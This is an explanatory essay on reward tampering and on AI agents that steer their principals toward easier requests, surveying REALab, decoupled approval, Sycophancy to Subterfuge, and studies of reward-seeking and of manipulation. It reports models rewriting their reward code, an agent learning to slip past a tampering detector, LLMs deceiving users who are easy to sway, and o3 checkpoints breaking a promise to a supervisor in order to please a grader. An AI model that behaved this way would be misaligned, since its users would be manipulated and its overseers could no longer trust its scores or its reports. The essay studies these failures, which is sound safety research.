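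Direct learning involves the same choice between the householder's original wishes and their current ones. An agent that aims at the original wishes will keep scrubbing the oven even after the householder has sincerely stopped caring about it. If the agent aims at the current wishes, its actions can change them, so it can increase its reward by making them easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for the agent, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either led to influence that people may not want or was so cautious that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing. They also argue that the mathematics may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable, because the same influence can seem welcome when Bob's numbers stay the same but the story changes. For instance, many parents would approve if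 the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano practice that a child hates at first and later loves.

One of their examples consists entirely of instructions. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Treating both instructions as evidence doesn't settle which one to follow, because each may be good evidence of what Alice wanted when she gave it. An assistant that treats the first as final can't accept a genuine change of mind. One that always defers to the latest can earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health until she stops asking for healthy food.

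## What experiments show about tampering in trained systems

So far, every agent has pursued the objective its designers wrote down, so a diagram of that objective was enough to find what the agent could gain. Trained systems are less predictable because training produces a policy that scored well under the designers' scoring rule, and the policy may be pursuing something else that usually earns a good score. In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter address only "outer alignment", or whether the objective set by training is the right one. Their claims don't cover whether the trained model actually pursues that objective, which is called "inner alignment".

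### Training and use

Feedback during training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a household robot scores better while it is being trained after talking the householder into asking it to wipe the counter, it becomes more likely to persuade the householder again. Developers usually freeze the weights before people use the finished system. The robot then earns no score for wiping the counter, so it will steer the householder toward easy requests only if training has already given it a goal or habit that leads it to do so.

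Training can teach a model to induce easy instructions only if the model's behaviour affects its tasks. When developers take tasks from a fixed list and score one answer to each, the model's answers can't change its next task, so even a model that perfectly maximized its score would gain nothing by trying to induce easier ones. An incentive can appear when the model trains on long exchanges in which a person, or a program playing a person, chooses each request after reading the last reply. It also appears when developers retrain a deployed model on its users' ratings, if the training method credits an early remark for a later success.

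Everitt and Hutter model an agent that learns while it acts in the world. They expect many of their results to hold in some form for systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the button strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no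 reason to press it, because that would only train it to press buttons, and it would put away less rubbish.

One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that aim at it. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that try to maximize it.

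Turner points out that the theorems proving certain algorithms converge on the highest-reward policy require the agent to explore thoroughly. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real systems don't explore this way. In 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from reward without learning a model of the world.

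Critics reply that reward and the intended task rarely coincide perfectly. Suppose a scorer agrees with the designers on 95 tasks out of 100 and credits a wrong answer on the other five. A policy that always does the task earns 95 points, while one that gives whatever answer the scorer will credit earns 100. Training therefore favours the second policy if the model understands its situation well enough to find it. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* points out that a simple model-free algorithm can train a network that infers, from a run of failures, that the rewarding option has probably changed, and switches to maximize reward. The network behaves as though reward were its goal, even though the training algorithm does not represent reward as a goal.

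In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that models that write the expected test answers into their code are finding unintended ways to satisfy a specification, not trying to increase a reward signal for its own sake. He withdraws one of his earlier arguments. In 2022, he assumed that an agent would acquire its main goals before it had any idea of reward, but a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen its thoughts about reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. One reader replied that current systems do optimize for reward "in some very weak sense", since they try to solve the task as the tests define it, sometimes by tampering with the tests.

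Much of this dispute matters less for instructions than it seems to. A robot that learned to care about clean ovens has no reason to get the householder to ask for something else. But a robot that learned to care about completing requests does, even if it is indifferent to reward, and so does one that cares about the householder's approval. A robot could also have learned only a habit of suggesting easier jobs, because the suggestions came before good scores in training. Turner's argument gives some reason to doubt that a trained agent will seize its reward button, but it doesn't show that the agent won't influence its principal's requests.

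### A laboratory for tampering

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind built a simulated world in which agents could tamper with all their feedback. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, began by changing the Markov decision process, which normally assumes that reward reaches the agent intact. In their Corrupt Feedback MDP, the agent takes an action A_t at each step and also submits a query K_t, such as a question about how good some action would be. The supervisor's true feedback is

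D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t)

but the agent receives

D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})

where *c* is a corruption function. The corruption depends on the new state of the world, which the agent's action has helped to bring about. The designers judge the agent by a true reward function that it never sees.

REALab puts this scheme into a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. There is no reward channel, and feedback comes through "registers", which are physical objects that the agent can push, carry or throw. The main type is a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too. The researchers measure tampering by comparing the number written to a register with the number the agent reads from it. They acknowledge that this doesn't distinguish an agent that tampers actively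 from one that knocks the blocks by accident, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

Kumar and colleagues wanted the registers to stand for people as well as machines. A temporary corruption could represent a mistaken rating, and a lasting one could represent a change in what the user wants. One of their hypothetical cases is an assistant that persuades users that the services it can easily automate are the ones that matter most to them, which comes very close to inducing easy instructions. The REALab experiments don't test that case, because the apples keep the same value throughout and no principal decides what the agent should collect.

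### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy in this world. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent can choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step and ignore later steps. An algorithm that does this is called myopic.

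Myopia alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. If an agent tampers and then receives a rating for having done so, the tampering can raise that rating. In decoupled approval, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, then learns only from the rating:

1. In state *s*, draw an action *a* and a query *k* from the policy.
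2. Carry out *a*, which leads to the next state *s′*.
3. Receive the possibly corrupted rating *d̃* of *k*.
4. Change the policy's parameters in proportion to *d̃* · ∇ log π(k | s), which makes *k* more likely if the rating is high.

For example, suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent tampers with probability *p*. The extra 10 points go to whichever action it is asking about, so the average rating is 1 + 10*p* for working and 10*p* for tampering, which keeps working 1 point ahead for any value of *p*.

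Uesato and colleagues prove this for corruptions that are additive and query-independent, which means that tampering adds the same amount to every rating in a given state. The observed rating is then δ(s, k) + c(s′). Because the agent drew *k* and *a* independently, the corruption term contributes

E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

to the average update, since the second factor is always zero.

In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 point and a large apple behind a door was worth 10. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They averaged the results over two training runs.

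| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

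The baseline agent gained nothing by moving the registers, so its 6 per cent tampering rate roughly shows how often agents moved them by accident. Decoupling brought the policy gradient agent down to the same rate. But most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval and myopia, since the approval agents without decoupling already tampered far less. Those agents gathered apples normally and threw a register only when their route brought them next to one.

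The detector caught 98 per cent of episodes by a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to move the blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46 per cent of episodes. On the measured rate, the detector did worse than no detector, although results for standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

Under the 2021 taxonomy, moving the blocks is reward function tampering because it changes the output of the implemented reward function. The experiment shows that neural networks can learn such tampering when it is physically easy and highly rewarded. Its evidence for the remedy is more limited, because the supervisor was a network trained beforehand with access to the true rewards, and the agent had no way to influence its judgments.

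### Why decoupling is harder with instructions

In REALab, asking about throwing a block doesn't move the block. Asking the principal about a remark is much harder to separate from making the remark. If a robot asks the householder, "Would you approve if I told you that the counter looks worse than the oven?", it has already told them. The robot could avoid this only by asking someone else.

Instructions raise a similar difficulty. An agent can ask for a rating of an action it didn't take, but the instruction it receives comes from a person in the situation the agent has created. It could ask the householder, "What would you have wanted if I had said nothing?", but the remark has already been heard and may influence the answer.

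Persuasion also breaks the assumption behind the proof. A button that adds 10 to every rating leaves the order of the ratings unchanged, but a householder who now prefers a clean counter rates counter-wiping higher and oven-cleaning lower. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They mention "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings in particular, and suggest that the guarantee might still hold if agents take such actions rarely enough.

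We can make that suggestion concrete with an example that isn't in the paper. Suppose a householder would rate a leading question at 0.2 before hearing it and at 1 once it has persuaded them, and rates honest work at 0.5 in either case. If the robot asks the leading question with probability *p*, and asks for ratings independently, the question's average rating is

0.2(1 − p) + 1 · p = 0.2 + 0.8p

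This exceeds 0.5 when *p* is above 0.375. Decoupled training would therefore suppress the leading question in a robot that rarely asks it, but reinforce it in a robot that already asks it about half the time. An ordinary approval agent would always learn from the rating of 1.

Myopia transfers better than decoupling. A myopic agent gives later work no weight, so *n* equals 1 in the condition for worthwhile inducement, (n − 1)q(e − h) > h. The left side is then zero, so inducement is never worthwhile. But this depends on what counts as a step. If developers give one score to an entire conversation, a model can suggest an easier job, get the user's agreement and complete the job before the score arrives. Uesato and colleagues similarly note that a single high-level action may start a long sequence that includes tampering.

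### Language models that rewrite or influence their scoring

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist that recorded the model's own work. They then tested the models on a task where they could rewrite the code that computed their reward, which they had not been trained to do. The models occasionally did so, in 8 of about 33,000 trials according to a later essay by Turner, who takes this as evidence that these systems don't care much about reward itself. The low rate supports his view, but the result also shows that training on milder exploits can lead a model to attempt a more serious one. Rewriting the code is reward function tampering under both versions of Everitt and Hutter's taxonomy.

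User feedback is closer to the case of instructions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who gave higher ratings as a result. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users would hide most of this behaviour. It counts as feedback tampering in the 2019 taxonomy, but the researchers measured how the models obtained good ratings, not whether they got users to ask for less.

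### Testing for reward-seeking directly

Turner's later essay complains that nobody can reliably tell why a model acted as it did, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, address this by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader favours some feature *f* and that the developer favours its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

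gap = (rate of *f* when the grader favours it) − (rate of *f* when the developer favours it)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader when the two disagree. The researchers put the claims in training documents instead of prompts because a capable model may disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. An earlier version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78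 percentage points.

The same trend appeared on average across fourteen coding tests, though its strength varied by test. In each test, the grader and another authority preferred different programming styles. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. A separate model that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

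The absolute rates in these results are harder to interpret than the differences between them. With the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because both contained a lot about honesty. The researchers also describe reward-seeking as specific to a model and a kind of task, so a model that follows its grader when coding may not do so in ordinary conversation. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used.

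The results are still strong evidence against the idea that trained models ignore how they are scored. They don't show that Turner's prediction has failed, because that would require a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself, and these models did not alter their graders. Breaking a promise to satisfy a grader is closer to gaming than to tampering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, also separates reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult tests by rote, without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeking model can behave well when it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

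In one of their examples of reward-seeking, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. It didn't try to get the user to change the request, because the grader would reward the answer anyway. A model would have more reason to get the request changed if it believed that the grader checked answers against the user's latest request.

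Developers also reported cases in 2026 in which models targeted the processes that scored them. Such a case is tampering only if the model changed the scoring process or the information that process received.

### Steering people towards easier requests

*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in conversations of several turns, compares models told to respect users' autonomy with models told to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user towards a particular option or prolonging the conversation. Under the second kind of instruction, scores for making users dependent were 0.70 higher and scores for emotional blackmail were 0.36 higher. This is evidence about ability, since the researchers supplied the goal. It doesn't show that a model scored on success would adopt such a goal, and the option wasn't easier for the model to deliver.

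No published experiment appears to measure whether an agent steers its principal towards easier instructions. The simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans made users' clicks easier to get, but the users never told it what to do. Williams and colleagues studied people who both made requests and gave ratings, but they recorded only the effect on the ratings. REALab's registers could in principle represent a principal's choice of task, but nobody seems to have used them that way.

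Such an experiment would need a principal who chooses the next task after hearing from the agent, and at least two tasks on which the agent's success rates differ by a known amount. A model may recommend the counter more often than the oven because the counter is dirtier, not because it is avoiding hard work. To control for this, the researchers could train two copies, one that is good at ovens and one that is good at counters, and give both the same kitchen and the same principal. If each copy's advice favoured the job it was better at, they would then have to check how much of the difference came from honest advice about what the copy could do. They could tell the principal both success rates beforehand and see whether the copies still favoured different jobs.
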